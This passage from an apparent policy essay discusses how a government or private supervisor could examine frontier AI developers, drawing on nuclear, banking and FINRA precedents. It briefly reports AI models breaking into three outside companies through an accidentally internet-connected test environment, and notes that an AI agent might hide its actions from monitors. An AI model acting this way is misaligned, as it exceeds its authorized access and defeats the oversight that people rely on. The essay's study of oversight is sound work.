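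Anthropic took much longer to discover its incidents. After OpenAI's announcement, it searched its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that nobody detected the break-ins when they happened. The public learned of them only because Anthropic chose to disclose them.

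Companies in other industries also miss problems, such as the corrosion at Davis-Besse and the broken power line at Beaver Valley. Nuclear regulators deal with this by requiring companies to look for them. After the cracks at Oconee, the NRC told other plants to report on their own inspections. Anthropic did roughly the same thing voluntarily after the OpenAI incident. An AI supervisor could require every developer to search its logs after a serious incident at one of them, and to report by a set date even if it finds nothing.

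Unlike a corroded reactor head, however, an AI agent might hide its actions from the monitor, so a developer's honest report that it found nothing is weaker evidence than a similar report from a nuclear plant. Victims and cloud computing companies should therefore be able to report to the same supervisor, which could match their accounts with the developer's logs. Otherwise a reporting system would mostly cover the incidents that developers are good at detecting, and officials might wrongly conclude that these were the only ones.

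### There are only a few frontier developers

Regulators often publish industry-wide figures to inform the public without revealing any one company's data, but this works badly when the industry has only a few companies. Suppose a supervisor announces that AI leads an average of 20% of the research at three developers. If one developer has already published its figure of 26%, readers can calculate that the other two average 17%. Each of those two knows its own figure, so it can work out the other's exactly.

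Incident summaries are also hard to anonymize. Almost any useful description of the Hugging Face attack would identify the companies involved, even in the anonymized yearly reports that California and New York plan. Developers may therefore write their confidential reports expecting to be publicly identified.

The small number of companies also concentrates expertise. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can properly test frontier models the scarcest resource, and say expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. Thomas uses about $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a very good AI engineer. At that rate, five teams of 20 such engineers, each about the size of the Fed's teams at the biggest banks, would cost $100 million a year in pay alone. That is more than six times the whole budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

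Freedman and Hadfield are more optimistic, because evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio already have much of the necessary expertise. They think the missing piece is a system that requires companies to use that expertise. Thomas would fund a private regulator through a levy on companies that provide computing power, because he doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn $1 million. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships in exchange for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that stop evaluators from treating the work as a step toward a job at a developer.

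A supervisor could also manage with fewer star engineers than Thomas's benchmark implies. Much of the work is comparing documents, checking logs and asking why two figures differ, which good auditors can learn to do. The argument against anonymous totals is stronger, and the supervisor should stop relying on them. It could instead publish less sensitive figures under each company's name, and the rest once they are out of date.

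### The reports would be worth stealing

A thief could use a stolen bank examination report to embarrass the bank or trade on the information, but might learn from an AI supervisor's files how to make a model more capable, get around its monitors, or use it in a cyberattack. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a body with early access to every frontier developer would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets. They point out that no examination by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset.

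That contrast holds for brokerage firms but not for nuclear power, where the NRC has long held plans showing how plants guard themselves and their fuel. AI developers are already targets, so the added danger depends on what the supervisor copies and how well it protects the copies. Examiners rarely need to keep a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, on a government computer.

Some lessons from an AI developer are dangerous to share even with other developers. A nuclear plant that explains why a valve failed can make every other plant safer, but an AI company that explains what is speeding up its research can help competitors speed up too. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, used this argument to defend the company's redactions in METR's November assessment, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said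 the details were also commercially sensitive, and accepted that leaving them out made METR's work harder to check.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. This is a decent compromise for a voluntary review, but a company that argues for secrecy on safety grounds also has a commercial reason to want it, so a public supervisor should decide for itself whether a detail is too dangerous to publish.

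Nguyen and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure: unclassified ratings, findings that stay confidential between the body and the developer, and classified details of what a model can do. They would define the levels before the first classified finding, because national security restrictions tend to expand when nobody has set their limits. This would protect the secrets reasonably well, but few people could tell whether the supervisor had drawn the right conclusion. An inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearances would therefore have to check its work.

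### The government has its own interests in AI

Confidentiality can protect a company from its competitors but not from the government that receives its report. The US government buys AI, promotes American AI companies, and wants to stay ahead of China. A report of a dangerous new ability might therefore interest the military, alarm export control officials, or embarrass a president who has promised rapid growth. Bank supervisors also face political pressure, but a bank's risk report seldom describes something the government would like to use.

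An AI company might fear government action like the Commerce Department's export controls of June 2026, which blocked foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* reports that both companies called the government's moves excessive for the safety issues officials had identified. Thomas reports that the restrictions ended through informal negotiations.

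These events don't show that the government punished candor. Another company had found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, so a confidential report from Anthropic probably didn't lead to the controls. OpenAI's experience may even suggest that companies lose less by talking to officials before release than by facing restrictions afterwards, though the two models and their problems were different. A proper test would need a case where a company volunteered something officials didn't know and couldn't soon have learned elsewhere.

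But companies don't need proof of punishment to become cautious. They saw officials respond to a safety problem with a severe measure and no explanation. If another developer found a similar problem, its lawyer would have good reason to recommend telling the government as little as the law allows.

Officials might instead ignore bad news because they want the industry to succeed. In July a new Chinese model contributed to a fall in AI-related stocks. David Sacks, who still advises President Trump on technology, blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. Thomas notes that the Commerce Department, which houses the government's AI testers, traditionally promotes industry interests. The same department imposed the export controls, so a developer that confides in the testers can't be sure how other officials will use the information.

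Congress faced a similar conflict with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and gave the regulatory work to the new NRC. An AI law could similarly separate the supervisor from officials who promote or buy AI. It could also restrict what other agencies do with a confidential report.

Such protections would be weaker today than in 1974, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas would therefore give the day-to-day work to a private body. Its board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. This would help protect the evaluators from political pressure, but the Commerce Department could still impose export controls on a model after learning of a problem from the private body.

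The strongest objection to the comparison is that AI companies and their supervisor have no long history of working together. Bank examination depends on banks trusting officials to use what they learn mainly for supervision, and that trust has had decades to form. A statute can promise AI companies the same treatment, but they will probably hold back until they have seen the government keep that promise after receiving an unwelcome report. Until then, the supervisor would have to rely more on records it can check and less on what companies volunteer.

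### Whether other industries are better models

Some writers think nuclear power is a poor comparison for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They oppose attempts to restrict control of powerful models to a few organizations, and they would put more effort into making society resilient to accidents and misuse. If they are right, dedicated examination teams would be excessive. But they also want governments to gather better evidence of how AI is used and how it fails, and reports from developers could supply some of it.

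Amodei wrote in *Policy on AI Exponential* in June 2026 that cars, airplanes or drugs were the best analogy for AI, at least at its current stage. Freedman and Hadfield also cite aircraft and drug trials, and financial audits, as cases where someone other than the company decides whether its evidence is good enough. These comparisons suit models that a company is about to release. They are less useful for AI research automation, because a car in the factory doesn't help design the next one. Anthropic conceded in its proposals, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, that plans for resilience against loss of control and automated research were less developed than those for other dangers.

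FINRA, a private regulator under government supervision, has become the most popular alternative. Thomas argues that such a regulator can write rules faster than an agency and pay its staff more, and that Congress has used the same arrangement for futures trading and the electricity grid. The Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, so it would not apply to a private regulator, though it would cover reports that the regulator passed to its government supervisor. Nguyen and colleagues worry about industry funding. They compare the arrangement to credit ratings, where the companies that issued debt paid for the ratings and public trust collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. They would let the industry pay only for shared testing tools and similar infrastructure, not for writing the safety standards.

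FINRA's board has 12 public members and 10 from the industry, and Thomas would also give independent members a majority. But FINRA oversees thousands of firms, so most have no seat on its board. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so nearly every company under examination could have someone on the board that hears its appeals. The board would need strict rules to keep members out of their own companies' cases, and probably out of their competitors' too.
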